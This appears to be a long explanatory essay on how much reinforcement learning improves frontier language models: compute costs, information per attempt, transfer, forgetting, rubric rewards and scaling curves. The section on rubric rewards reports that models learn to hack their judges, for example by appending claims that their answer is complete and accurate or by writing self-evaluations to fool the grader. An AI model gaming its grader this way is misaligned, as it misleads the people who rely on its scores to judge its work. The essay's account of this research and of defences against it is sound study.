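Ord's 10,000 is therefore a fair round number, though slightly high. The limit on scores matters more for predictions, because a model at 88% has little left to gain on AIME, and the charts don't show how much the next tenfold increase would help on harder problems.

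All the RL curves come from OpenAI. Ord argues that other leading companies can't be getting notably better returns, because their models are about equally good. But a company with a better method might have reached the same scores with much less RL compute, and outsiders don't know how much each company used.

The gains from additional RL compute depend heavily on the training method. Epoch AI notes that for each tenfold increase in compute, the recipe developed by Khatri and colleagues raised scores more than twice as much as GRPO, a widely used algorithm. If OpenAI's curve became twice as steep, Ord's factor of 10,000 would fall to 100. Those experiments were much smaller than the training of o1 and o3, so they don't show that leading models have improved this much. However, OpenAI had little reason to economise while RL was a small part of its costs, and Epoch AI thinks better algorithms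 and more varied tasks have probably improved the returns since. Ord's factor of 10,000 is best read as describing OpenAI's early reasoning models.

### How much a model learns from each token

In *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2025), Ord also gives a theoretical reason to expect poor returns. Picking one token from a vocabulary of 100,000 takes about 16 bits of information, so a model can learn at most about that much from each token in pretraining. As the model gets better at prediction, each token provides less new information, usually about 3 bits by Ord's estimate.

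In RLVR, a whole attempt may receive only a verdict of right or wrong. If the model's chance of success is p, the verdict carries on average

−p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p) bits

This is 1 bit when p is 50%, 0.47 bits at 10%, and 0.08 bits at 1% or 99%. An attempt of 10,000 tokens provides at most 0.0001 bits per token, or 30,000 times less than pretraining. For a software task that takes a million tokens, the ratio is 3 million.

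The totals differ just as much. A million attempts provide at most a million bits, or 125 kilobytes, while Kimi K2's pretraining text provided almost 6 terabytes at 3 bits per token. Generating attempts also takes more computing time than processing the same amount of pretraining text. *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026) explains that a model can process existing text in parallel, but it has to generate an attempt one token at a time, and moving data in and out of memory slows this down.

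Bits don't measure usefulness, though. Much of what a model learns in pretraining has little value, such as the exact wording of a hasty website comment, while knowing whether an attempt succeeded is nearly always useful. Ord makes this point himself and adds that his figures are upper limits on what a model could learn. Tasks that give partial credit can also provide more than one bit. One forum reader objected that, by this count, perhaps a millionth of the information in o3 came from RL, yet o3 was obviously much better than the model it started from.

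A small change to a model can have a large effect when the model already has the necessary knowledge. For example, the habit of checking an answer before giving it takes little information to describe but can help with thousands of different problems. Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret* discusses one way engineers already use a similar idea, which is to leave a model's original weights alone and train a much smaller set of added ones. Hugging Face's *TRL documentation*, a guide to a post-training library, says reinforcement learning needs fewer added weights than other fine-tuning because each attempt provides only about one bit of information.

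The information argument also doesn't quite explain the charts. If RL always needed 10,000 times as much compute as pretraining to learn the same thing, its curve would start later but be just as steep. Another forum reader pointed this out, and Ord agreed. A flatter curve would require RL to become less efficient as training goes on.

Longer attempts might explain part of this. When DeepSeek trained R1-Zero, the average attempt grew steadily from about 500 tokens to about 9,000 over 8,000 steps. If length grows in proportion to the number of steps, total compute grows with the square of that number, so 100 times as much compute allows only 10 times as many steps. If scores also rise by the same amount for each tenfold increase in steps, a plot of scores against compute is half as steep as it would be at a fixed length. Ord wasn't sure his assumptions held. A developer could reduce the problem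 by limiting the length of attempts.

### Better answers or longer ones

Ord also estimated how much of the improvement comes from training itself and how much from the longer reasoning that training makes possible. He used Epoch AI's data on two Anthropic models, the reasoning model Claude 3.7 Sonnet and the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which he assumed was its starting point. He drew a line through the reasoning model's scores at different answer lengths to estimate what it would score with answers as short as the earlier model's. The difference between that score and the earlier model's actual score is his estimate of the gain from training itself.

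| Test | Gain at the same length | Further gain from longer reasoning | Share from longer reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH level 5, competition mathematics | 6 points | 28 points | 82% |
| GPQA Diamond, science | 9 points | 15 points | 63% |
| OTIS Mock AIME, mathematics | 4 points | 45 points | 92% |

Some of these gains required about 30 times as many tokens. Epoch AI's own analysts had attributed about half the gain to training after comparing the earlier model to the reasoning model with its thinking stage turned off. But the reasoning model's answers were still about twice as long as the earlier model's. Ord's method corrects for this, so his figures better estimate the gain at a fixed length.

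But these results come from a single pair of models, and Anthropic hasn't confirmed that the later model was trained from the earlier one. The earlier model had also been post-trained, so the gain at a fixed length excludes whatever that training had added to the base model.

The percentages also depend on which change comes first in the calculation. If the earlier model could not have used extra tokens, giving it 30 times as many would have added nothing, and all 34 points on MATH would be due to training. Ord agrees that RL made the longer reasoning useful. He separates the two because a company pays for training once, but for longer reasoning every time someone uses the model.

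The same issue limits his exchange rate between RL and inference. One reader asked whether Grok 4 as it was after pretraining, with perhaps 10,000 times less RL, could match the finished model if it had 100 times as much inference compute. The reader doubted it, because extra reasoning stops helping at some point, and more RL raises the level at which that happens. If the earlier model can't complete a task however long it reasons, no amount of inference compute is equivalent to the training.

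### Whether long reasoning stays expensive

Epoch AI agrees with Ord that, when a model can already solve a task with more reasoning, paying for the reasoning is often cheaper than doing more RL. It disagrees mainly about how long the expense lasts, estimating that the cost of reaching a given level of ability falls very roughly five- to tenfold a year. Reaching about 27% on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics, took 43 million output tokens with o4-mini in April 2025 but about 5 million with GPT-5.2 in December. GPT-5.2 cost more per token, so the total cost fell only about threefold, or about fivefold at an annual rate.

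Cheaper chips, more concise reasoning and distillation all contribute to this fall in costs. Suppose a long solution costs 30 times as much as a short answer. A company that generates a million long solutions to train a cheaper model then spends as much as it would on 30 million short answers. If the distilled model gives short answers to a billion questions, generating the training data adds 3% to the cost of answering them. Long answers to all of them would have cost 30 times as much as short ones. The saving is real only if the distilled model does equally well, and Epoch AI warns that heavily distilled models seem more brittle and do disproportionately well on benchmarks. Its estimate of the fall in costs may therefore be too high for everyday work.

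The newest abilities may stay expensive even when the cost of existing ones falls fast. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) found in *The Price of Progress* that the price of a given benchmark score had fallen remarkably fast, but that much of the progress on benchmarks had required more expensive models. Epoch AI similarly predicts in *Is a compute crunch coming?* that if demand keeps growing as it has, the best models will cost more to use, while most people switch to smaller ones that soon catch up with today's best. Ord may therefore be right about the leading models while Epoch AI is right about what most users pay a year or two later.

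Models may also use more tokens because they are doing larger tasks. Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* argues that a larger task takes more work for a person as well as for a model. Suppose a person earns $50 an hour, and a model does an hour of that person's work for $5. If a better model can do a ten-hour task for $50, the price per task has risen tenfold, but it is still a tenth of what the person would charge. The increase becomes unsustainable only if the model's cost keeps rising as a share of the person's. Redwood suspects that most progress in 2025 was sustainable in this sense, but illustrates this with invented data. A reader suggested testing the claim by checking whether the cost of a task grows faster than the length of task that models can complete.

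Ord doubts that customers will pay much more for each question. Many consumers pay about $20 a month, or less than a dollar a day, and he thinks most people would not pay more than about $10 a day in the near future. A 1,000-fold increase in inference per question would therefore require cheaper computation. Companies might pay far more for a model that can complete a whole software project, so this limit is likely to affect consumer products first.

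### How much compute goes into post-training

If RL is still a small part of training, developers can keep increasing it cheaply. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google don't publish what share of training goes to RL for their leading models, so the evidence comes from other developers and from estimates.

In January 2025, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei wrote that all companies were still spending little on the RL stage, in a passage quoted in Signal to Noise's *4 AI Numbers that Surprised Me This Week*. That July, xAI showed a chart at the launch of Grok 4 in which RL compute was about equal to pretraining compute. The chart had no numbers, so RL's share of the total can only be put at roughly half. OpenAI seems to have moved more slowly. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* estimates that GPT-5's final training run was smaller than GPT-4.5's, and suggests that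 OpenAI chose not to spend the time needed to expand post-training further.

The clearest statements of 2026 come from Cursor, which makes programming software and trains its own coding models. *Introducing Composer 1.5* (2026) says Cursor used 20 times as much RL as for the previous version, on the same pretrained model, and that post-training took more compute than the base model's pretraining. Cursor says 85% of the compute for Composer 2.5, released in May, went into additional training and RL. That model started from Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.5, a later version of the trillion-parameter Kimi K2. If the other 15% is Moonshot's earlier training, Cursor added almost six times as much compute as Moonshot had used.

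The 85% includes further pretraining on code as well as post-training. Cursor is also unusual because it starts from a base model that another company paid to pretrain. A company that pretrains its own models has to pay for both stages, so Cursor's figure doesn't show how Anthropic or Google divide their compute. Still, one developer has found it worthwhile to use far more compute on a model of this size after its original pretraining than during it.

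RL's share of chip time is also larger than its share of operations, because generating attempts uses chips less efficiently than pretraining does. If RL were half as efficient, for example, and used as many operations as pretraining, it would occupy the chips for twice as long, or two thirds of the total time. RL can therefore become the main expense before it accounts for most of the operations.

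By mid-2026, at least two developers had reached the end of Ord's cheap phase. It is plausible but unconfirmed that the three largest companies had too.

### A one-time boost

Some readers who accept much of Ord's argument are more hopeful about pretraining. One of them describes the growth of RLVR from 2025 to 2027 as a one-time boost. Raising RL compute from 1% to 100% of pretraining compute multiplies it by 100 but only about doubles total training compute. After that, RL compute can grow only as fast as the company's whole training budget.

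On this view, a lack of larger data centres has held back pretraining. SemiAnalysis' *RL Environments and RL for Science* reports that OpenAI built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on the same base model, GPT-4o, so that 18 months of gains came from post-training alone. OpenAI tried a larger base model in GPT-4.5 and found the results disappointing. But GPT-4.5 used only about ten times as much compute as GPT-4, whereas each earlier generation used about 100 times as much as the one before. Ord replies that a larger pretraining run may still improve prediction as expected but bring fewer practical benefits, perhaps because developers have already used the best text.

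Growth could also continue after the one-time boost. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* estimates that training compute for leading language models grows fivefold each year. If RL compute grew at that rate, it would increase tenfold in about 17 months and 10,000-fold in a little under six years. Few expect the rate to last that long. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), OpenAI and Anthropic can grow quickly for a few years by taking a larger share of the world's AI chips, but scaling further would require an economic transformation. Ord's millionfold increase is out of reach either way, but the tenfold or hundredfold increase he allowed for looks feasible within about three years.

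Epoch AI's index of model capabilities has risen by about 14 points a year since reasoning models appeared. But developers have improved their base models, training data and RL methods at the same time, and the index can't separate their effects, so progress since Ord wrote doesn't show whether he was right.

RL could also take most of the compute even if its returns are worse than pretraining's. Another forum reader gives the example of a company that would do best to put 5% of its compute into RL if the only abilities that counted were those that either pretraining or RL can teach. The company might still put 70% into RL, because some valuable skills come only from practice. Text for pretraining may also run out before RL tasks do.

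Pretraining and RL compete for money, but gains from pretraining can carry over after RL. Sasha Rush of Cursor writes in *A technical report on Composer 2* that lowering the loss in pretraining also improved the model's performance after RL. Cursor spent most of Composer 2.5's compute on additional training, but it is now training a much larger model from scratch with SpaceXAI (formerly xAI), using ten times as much total compute.

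## The view that the gains stay within the trained tasks

Even a company that can afford far more reinforcement learning has to choose which tasks to train its model on. The fourth view is that a model improves at those tasks and closely related ones, but stays near its pretrained level at everything else. More post-training would then keep adding skills to a trillion-parameter model without making it much more intelligent in general.

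### Strengths that follow the training

Forum writers who hold this view point out that current models are uneven. A model can be excellent at competitive programming and still be mediocre at booking plane tickets. They argue that this happens because pretraining gives a model an enormous number of facts but only a weak ability to work out something unfamiliar from the information in front of it. RLVR makes that ability strong, but only on topics that the training tasks cover well. Far from those topics, the model falls back to what pretraining gave it. People have a higher general baseline, so they can often reason well about subjects they have barely studied.

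If this view is right, larger pretraining runs raise a model's baseline on topics that RLVR hasn't covered, and RLVR on more topics widens the range where the model exceeds that baseline. A bigger change would come if models could train themselves on a new topic as soon as they encountered it. AI systems may take over much of the routine work of writing practice tasks, which would extend RLVR to new topics faster than people can, but some kinds of work may not suit RLVR at all.

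Critics of this account reply that much of what RLVR teaches isn't tied to a topic. A model that practises mathematics or code also practises breaking a task into steps, checking its own work and keeping to a plan. Small gains in these habits matter most on long tasks. If a model's reliability per step rises from 95% to 99%, its chance of completing a 5-step task goes from 77% to 95%, but its chance of completing a 50-step task goes from 8% to 61%.

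### Building skills in one at a time

Dwarkesh Patel used the same unevenness to argue that models are not close to learning as people do. In his self-published essay *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, he notes that a supply chain of companies builds environments to teach models skills such as using a web browser or making financial models in Excel. People don't rehearse every program they might need. Patel argues that building in these skills beforehand is pointless if models will soon learn on the job as people do, and that if they won't, artificial general intelligence (AGI), which he defines as the ability to automate about 95% of knowledge work, isn't imminent.

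Patel's best example comes from a dinner with a biologist and an AI researcher. The biologist said she had recently been looking at slides and deciding whether a dot was a macrophage, a type of immune cell, or only looked like one. The researcher answered that image classification is a textbook problem and that they could easily train a model for it. He thinks this answer misses what makes people useful. It wouldn't be worth building a training set for the way one laboratory prepares its slides, and then another for that laboratory's next small task.

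Some researchers object that reinforcement learning only has to produce an excellent AI researcher, which could then work out how to make models learn on the job. Patel finds it implausible that a system without a child's ability to learn would solve a problem that people have worked on for most of a century. He adds that a company expecting this would have no need to teach its models PowerPoint. Another objection is that teaching a skill once in training costs less than teaching it again for each customer. Patel accepts this for common tools such as browsers, but says most jobs also depend on skills specific to one company.

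The companies' spending on environments is weaker evidence than Patel suggests. A developer can sell a model that handles spreadsheets now, so the training makes sense even if a better way of learning replaces it in three years. The macrophage example is harder to answer, because no amount of general training could include the habits of one laboratory. Patel himself expects AGI within a decade or two, and he expects learning on the job to improve gradually and perhaps reach human level in 5 to 10 years.

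### The claim that other abilities erode

In November 2024, two months after OpenAI released o1, Aidan McLaughlin argued more strongly in *The Problem with Reasoners* that reasoning models do not meaningfully generalise beyond their training, and that more reinforcement learning at a fixed model size "seems to eat away at other competencies". By OpenAI's own figures, o1-preview did worse than GPT-4o at personal writing and no better at editing text, at six times the price. On a test of emotional understanding, the smaller o1-mini only matched the much older GPT-3.5 Turbo. McLaughlin quoted Nathan Lambert, who trains models with reinforcement learning, as saying that at a certain point in training "normal evaluations have totally tanked", and warned that o3 might end up able to do only mathematics.

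That didn't happen, since o3 was also good at coding and science. The evidence was thin even in 2024. Model size could explain o1-mini's result, and Lambert was describing a model partway through training, so later stages might repair the problem. McLaughlin himself liked o1-preview for unusual tasks, though he credited its size rather than its reasoning. To find out whether reinforcement learning erodes other abilities, researchers have to train the same model in different ways and compare the results.

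### Training on mathematics and testing on everything else

*Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* (Huan, Li and colleagues, 2025) compares supervised fine-tuning with RLVR by training Qwen3-14B-Base each way on the same set of mathematics problems. The fine-tuning used a larger Qwen model's correct solutions. The table shows average scores on four tests of each kind.

| Tests | Base model | After supervised fine-tuning | After reinforcement learning |
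|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 27.7% | 49.8% | 53.8% |
| Other reasoning, such as science, code and planning | 30.2% | 45.3% | 51.0% |
| Tasks with little reasoning, such as following instructions | 45.7% | 21.1% | 53.2% |

(Huan and colleagues give 60.0% where the table has 51.0%, but the four scores behind that average don't support it.)

On these figures, practice in mathematics helped with nearly everything, provided the model learned from its own attempts. But two thirds of the gain in other reasoning came from ACPBench, a planning test on which the base model scored 10.7% and the reinforcement-learning model 65.4%. Cheng and colleagues measured the same base model at 54.3% on ACPBench, so it could probably already plan but didn't answer in the form that Huan and colleagues' version of the test required. The average gain on the other three reasoning tests was 9.5 points, which is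 still substantial. After mathematics training, Qwen's scores on instruction-following and spotting false answers rose in Huan and colleagues' experiment but fell in Cheng and colleagues', so small changes on such tests probably depend on details of the training and the prompts.

*Breaking Barriers* (Hu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) reports a much gloomier result. It compared 18 open models trained by reinforcement learning with the models they started from, on 16 benchmarks. Accuracy rose by an average of 2.9 points in the fields a model had trained on and fell by 3.2 points in the others. A few extreme cases affect these averages. One 7-billion-parameter coding model gained 30 points in its own field and lost 23 elsewhere, and that loss accounts for about 1.3 of the 3.2 points if every model counts equally.

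Hu and colleagues then trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model separately on mathematics, code, and questions from knowledge-heavy fields, with 40,000 problems each. Training on mathematics improved performance on code, and vice versa, but neither reliably improved performance in law, finance or medicine. This partly reconciles the two studies, because several of the outside tests Huan and colleagues used were code or science. Many of the models Hu and colleagues compared had also started from versions already trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning, so their starting scores already included any general benefit of learning to reason.

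Mathematics may be a poor test of transfer. *When Domains Interact* (2026) reports that Qwen3-4B-Base gained about 20 points on a mathematics test whichever field it was trained on, while its scores on logic and puzzles rose mainly when it was trained on those. A gain that almost any training produces looks more like ability already acquired in pretraining than like transfer. Transfer can also depend on direction. In *Learning Generative Selection for Best-of-N* (2026), training a model to pick the best of several mathematics answers also made it better at picking the best code, but training on code did little for mathematics.

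### Whether reinforcement learning forgets less

Supervised fine-tuning more than halved Qwen's average score on the tasks that require less reasoning. *SFT-as-Context Mitigates Forgetting in Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports a similar drop, with fine-tuning lowering scores for general abilities by 33.2 points on average.

Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, offer an explanation. They trained a 3-billion-parameter model on mathematics, science questions or tool use, with dozens of settings for each method, so they could compare models that had learned the new task equally well. Reinforcement learning left scores on six older tests almost unchanged, while fine-tuning lowered them. The amount of forgetting depended on how far the model's answers to the new task had moved from its original ones, as measured by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

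KL = Σ π₀(y) ln [π₀(y) / π(y)]

Here π₀(y) and π(y) are the probabilities of answer y before and after training.

Shenfeld and colleagues tested the idea on a small network that had to respond to a handwritten digit with any even digit if it was even, or any odd digit if it was odd. Suppose that, given a 4, the network answers "4" 60% of the time, "8" 20% and "9" 20%. Reinforcement learning rewards both even answers, so it might change these rates to 74%, 25% and 1%. Fine-tuning on labels that call every even digit "8" might change them to 1%, 98% and 1%. Both networks are then right 99% of the time, but the divergence is 0.43 in the first case and 2.74 in the second.

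The divergence explained 96% of the variation in forgetting in their experiments with these digits and 71% in the language models. The algorithm itself didn't matter. Fine-tuning on answers chosen to minimize the divergence caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning, and fine-tuning on the answers of a model trained by reinforcement learning did as well as reinforcement learning itself. A model trained by reinforcement learning keeps its old skills because it learns only from answers it already gives fairly often, which is also why critics think it has trouble finding new ones.

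Two smaller results fit this account. *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* (2026) reports that a 3-billion-parameter model trained with reinforcement learning kept more of its internal circuits intact but learned the new task more slowly. *Counterexample Generation via Per-Theorem Symbolic Verifiers* (2026) describes a 4-billion-parameter model that learned to find mathematical counterexamples. Its score on ordinary school problems rose from 83% to 88% with reinforcement learning, but was 82% with fine-tuning alone.

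Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale*, found no such contrast. They compared models before and after almost 30 kinds of training and checked each question separately, because gains on some questions can hide losses on others in the overall score. They also subtracted the effect of guessing, since a model that only guesses on a four-option test would seem to forget about 19% of the questions between one run and the next. Reasoning training from a base model brought large gains in mathematics and logic and generally little forgetting, though forgetting was moderate for factual knowledge and large for culture. The effects of reinforcement learning and supervised fine-tuning were similar enough that Harmon and colleagues didn't separate them.

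The results probably conflict because Harmon and colleagues mostly tested finished public models, whose developers use varied data and well-tuned recipes, while Shenfeld and colleagues trained on one narrow task at a time. Losing old abilities therefore seems to be more a risk of careless or narrow training than an unavoidable effect of post-training. Larger models also forgot less in several of Harmon and colleagues' comparisons, which is mildly reassuring for trillion-parameter models if the trend holds at that size. But *CapTrack* (2026) points out that most studies of forgetting test only a small part of what people use models for, and rarely test how a model behaves in conversation.

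### Rewards for tasks without an exact check

Narrow gains would be less of a problem if developers could reward good work in any field. McLaughlin doubted that they could. At school, he wondered how to train a program to write philosophy essays, and reasoned that one rewarded by a teacher's grades would never surpass the teacher. A reader replied, in a discussion of *the problem with reasoners by aidan mclaughin*, that training needs only a judge slightly better at evaluating answers than the model is at producing them, not a perfect check. People can often recognise a better essay than they could write, so the model could surpass the teacher, but the judge has to keep its advantage as the model improves.

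Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026) compared an exact check with a learned judge in *Where and What to Reward?*. They trained versions of Qwen3-4B-Base on 5,000 problems or requests each. One version practised mathematics by RLVR. Another answered ordinary chat requests, and a reward model trained on human preferences scored its answers without correct answers to compare them with.

| Test | Base model | Mathematics with exact checks | Chat with a reward model |
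|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500, mathematics | 71.6% | 79.8% | 79.2% |
| HumanEval, coding | 58.5% | 82.9% | 82.3% |
| AlpacaEval 2, conversation | 4.3% | 29.9% | 61.2% |
| Arena-Hard, difficult requests | 26.5% | 64.2% | 79.4% |

Training on mathematics made the model much better at conversation, so the gains did not stay within the trained field. They did level off, though. Another model, trained on 46 times as many checkable questions from many subjects, reached only 30.3% on AlpacaEval. More surprisingly, training on chat improved mathematics almost as much as training on mathematics did. Yin and colleagues suggest that a good reward model may detect sound reasoning. Most of the gain in mathematics and code appeared with only 1,000 training prompts, which suggests that the training brought out ability the base model already had.

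A language model judged both conversation tests, and it may share the reward model's biases, most obviously a preference for long, neatly formatted answers. After Yin and colleagues corrected for length and formatting on Arena-Hard, the chat-trained model still led 77.0% to 62.8%.

A reward model gives a single score for reasons nobody can inspect. Rubrics, which are lists of written criteria for a particular question, make the reasons explicit. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, had OpenAI models write 7 to 20 criteria for each of about 40,000 medical and scientific questions, based on a reference answer. In one version, a judge model decides whether an answer meets each criterion, and the reward is

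r = Σ wⱼcⱼ / Σ wⱼ

where cⱼ is 1 if the answer meets criterion j and 0 if not, and wⱼ is the criterion's weight. An essential point has a weight of 1.0, an important one 0.7, an optional one 0.3, and avoiding a known mistake 0.9. With one criterion of each type, an answer that misses only the important point earns 2.2/2.9, or 0.76. RLVR is the special case with a single criterion, a correct answer.

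Showing the judge the whole list of criteria and asking for one overall score from 1 to 10 worked slightly better. In a test on 1,000 medical conversations from HealthBench, a 7-billion-parameter model trained this way scored 35.9%. Training with a judge that saw no criteria gave 23.9%, and training with a judge that compared each answer with a reference answer gave 31.7%. Rubrics written without a reference answer gave 32.0%. Much of the benefit therefore depended on having a good reference answer when writing the rubrics. GPT-4o-mini was the judge in both training and testing, which may have inflated the scores.

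Models learn to exploit such judges. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a judge's score as the answer's true quality plus the judge's biases and noise. Typical biases favour long answers, flattery, and answers that include claims about their own quality. If a real improvement to a medical answer would raise its score by 0.05, but a closing paragraph declaring the answer complete and accurate would raise it by 0.10, reinforcement learning will favour the paragraph. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) mentions real cases in which models wrote lengthy evaluations of their own answers to fool the grader.

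*Rubric Dropout* (2026) compared the training judge's scores with those of a stronger judge not used in training, and found that the models were learning to score higher with the training judge without writing better answers. Leaving out some of the rubric's criteria at random at each training step made the rubric harder to exploit, and raised the stronger judge's scores by up to 3% on one benchmark and 7% on another. *RubricArmor* (2026) instead looks for faults in a rubric and repairs them before training starts.

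Developers can also use exact checks where they exist and rubrics elsewhere. According to the survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), one such mixture did better than either kind of reward alone. Yin and colleagues found more of a trade-off when they trained on mathematics and chat together. Replacing the reward model with an exact check for the mathematics raised the MATH500 score by 2.4 points but lowered the AlpacaEval score by 7.5. Rewards without exact checks work, at least in models of up to 8 billion parameters, but developers can't scale up training on them as confidently as they could with the score of a Go game.

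### Predicting the next word as practice

A more radical way to escape narrow training is to have models practise on ordinary text, rewarding reasoning that leads to a good guess at the next word. This requires no specially built environments or rubrics, and it covers every subject people write about. Łukasz Kaiser, an OpenAI researcher and co-inventor of the transformer, the network design behind current language models, was discussing the idea in November 2025, which suggests that companies hadn't ruled it out.

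The difficulty is the amount of computation. Pretraining takes about six operations per active parameter for each token of text. If the model instead makes 16 attempts at each token, with 500 tokens of reasoning per attempt, it generates 8,000 tokens. Generating them takes about 16,000 operations per active parameter, and learning from them takes about 48,000 more. Each token of text therefore requires over 10,000 times as much computation as in pretraining. The computation used to pretrain Kimi K2 on 15.5 trillion tokens would be enough to train on only about 1.5 billion tokens this way.

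Critics say a larger model would make better use of the computation that goes into reasoning. A model with 500 times as many active parameters could predict the next word directly, using the same computation as 500 tokens of the smaller model's reasoning. Pretraining also improves the prediction directly, whereas reinforcement learning relies on trial and error to find which written thoughts help. They also think a network wastes most of its computation when it has to put its thinking into words one token at a time.

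This is a good argument if the aim is to predict text. Supporters care more about whether the reasoning learned this way would carry over to other work, and a larger model's lower prediction loss doesn't show whether it would. They also expect the method to become practical only around 2028 to 2030, when companies may have more computation than good text to use it on. A developer could reduce the computation needed by training the model only on words that take some thought to predict, such as the result of a calculation, since reasoning can't reveal which of two synonyms a writer chose.

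### Whether many skills add up to general ability

Even narrow training may teach a model how to learn. Transformer's *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough* makes this point about David Silver's plans. The strategy for learning chess tricks could transfer to protein folding, even though the tricks themselves wouldn't.

One reader of *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* answered Patel with a similar idea. Pretraining on a wide enough variety of text gave models general common sense about the world, and reinforcement learning in a wide enough variety of environments might likewise give them a general ability to get things done. Such a model could learn an unfamiliar job without any change to its weights, by trying things and keeping notes in files to reread later.

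Most of the transfer experiments can't test this argument, because they train on one field and the argument depends on training in many. *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks* (2026) is somewhat encouraging, since training on coding tasks raised Kimi K2.7 Code's scores on six outside benchmarks by 4.7 to 20.0 points. A more direct test would measure how quickly a model learns an entirely new task from instructions and its own notes, and whether adding unrelated environments to its training makes it learn faster.

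The same reader also questioned whether each model has to learn like a person. A company running tens of thousands of copies could use AI systems to identify skills the copies lack, build training environments for those skills, and train the next version on them. Suppose a person needs 30 attempts to learn a task and a model needs 1,000 times as many, or 30,000. If 10,000 copies each make one attempt a day, they reach that total in three days.

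Patel expects diminishing returns from such learning, since the millionth copy of an AI consultant is unlikely to encounter anything important that the others have missed. It would also work badly for his macrophage example, where only a few copies ever see one laboratory's slides. The reader conceded that a company could not train a model to win wars this way, because it can't send a thousand copies into a thousand different wars.

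## How gains depend on training compute and model size

A company that wants to train a model on many more tasks has to decide how much compute to use for reinforcement learning, and whether to pretrain a better model first. Researchers base such decisions on scaling laws, which are formulas that predict a model's performance from its size and training compute. Scaling laws for pretraining have existed since 2020, but the first large studies of reinforcement learning on language models date from late 2025. The main questions are whether the gains level off with more training when the model stays the same size, and whether a larger or longer-pretrained model gains more from the same reinforcement learning.

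### A curve with a ceiling

Khatri and colleagues spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours on the levelling-off question, a GPU-hour being one hour's work by one graphics processor. They describe the gains with an S-shaped curve:

R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B)

C is the RL compute in GPU-hours, and R(C) is the pass rate, the share of test attempts that succeed after that much training. R₀ is the starting pass rate. A is the ceiling, which the pass rate approaches but never reaches. C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half its possible gain. B sets the steepness, so a high B means most of the gain comes within a narrow range of compute around C_mid.

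Suppose R₀ is 0.3, A is 0.7, B is 1 and C_mid is 10,000 GPU-hours. The pass rate is 0.500 after 10,000 GPU-hours, 0.664 after 100,000 and 0.696 after a million. The last 900,000 GPU-hours add only about 3 percentage points.

The researchers tested the formula by fitting its curve to the first part of a training run and comparing its predictions with later scores. Every 100 steps, the model made 16 attempts at each of the 1,000 mathematics problems held back from training. The researchers left the first 1,500 GPU-hours out of the fit because scores rise in a different pattern there. For a model with 8 billion parameters, they fitted the curve up to 50,000 GPU-hours and continued training to 100,000. For Meta's Llama 4 Scout, a mixture-of-experts model with 17 billion active parameters, they fitted it up to 16,000 GPU-hours and continued to 45,000. The later scores followed the predicted curves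 closely in both cases.

By the end of training, the smaller model had almost stopped improving. Its fitted ceiling was 64.5%, with a C_mid of 10,909 GPU-hours and a B of 1.70. These values imply that it had made 93% of its possible gain after 50,000 GPU-hours and 98% after 100,000. Further training of the same kind would add at most 1.5 points.

But that ceiling applies to one model practising one set of problems in one way. The long runs went through the same 52,000 or so problems again and again, and changes to the training moved the ceiling:

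| Run | C_mid, GPU-hours | B | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion parameters, standard settings | 2,542 | 1.92 | 61.0% |
| Same, with longer reasoning | 11,272 | 1.89 | 64.5% |
| Same, with larger batches | 10,909 | 1.70 | 64.5% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 4,242 | 1.65 | 71.0% |

When Khatri and colleagues repeated the same run three times, the fitted ceiling varied by up to 1.5 points either way, so they treat differences of less than 2 points as noise. Scout, the larger model, had a 10-point advantage, well above that threshold. It also passed the smaller model's best result with a sixth of the RL compute.

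In the first two rows, the standard run has made 93% of its possible gain after 10,000 GPU-hours, while the run with longer reasoning has made only 44%. A developer who stopped there could easily choose the standard setting, which has the lower ceiling.

The training method can also cause a low ceiling. In one comparison, calculating the network's last layer with 32-bit numbers raised the fitted ceiling from 52% to 61%, because it reduced rounding differences between the machines that generate attempts and those that compute updates. But when the researchers removed this fix from their finished recipe, the 8-billion-parameter model did about as well. A run based on GRPO became unstable after 6,000 GPU-hours because too many attempts hit the length limit. So when a curve flattens, the model may have reached its limit or the training may have stopped working properly.

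### Why a straight line fits just as well at first

The main alternative is the log-linear law:

R(C) = R_ref + b × log₁₀(C / C_ref)

R_ref is the pass rate at a reference amount of compute, C_ref, and b is the gain in pass rate from each tenfold increase in compute. The formula has no ceiling. The OpenAI charts behind Ord's cost estimate show this pattern.

An S-shaped curve also looks straight in the middle. The table below uses the imaginary model from before and the straight line that best fits its scores between 2,500 and 40,000 GPU-hours.

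| GPU-hours | S-shaped curve | Straight line |
|---|---|---|
| 2,500 | 38.0% | 37.7% |
| 5,000 | 43.3% | 43.9% |
| 10,000 | 50.0% | 50.0% |
| 20,000 | 56.7% | 56.1% |
| 40,000 | 62.0% | 62.3% |
| 100,000 | 66.4% | 70.4% |
| 1,000,000 | 69.6% | 90.7% |

The two differ by at most about half a point up to 40,000 hours, which would be hard to notice in real results, but they are 21 points apart at a million hours. At ten million, the straight line reaches 111%, which is impossible.

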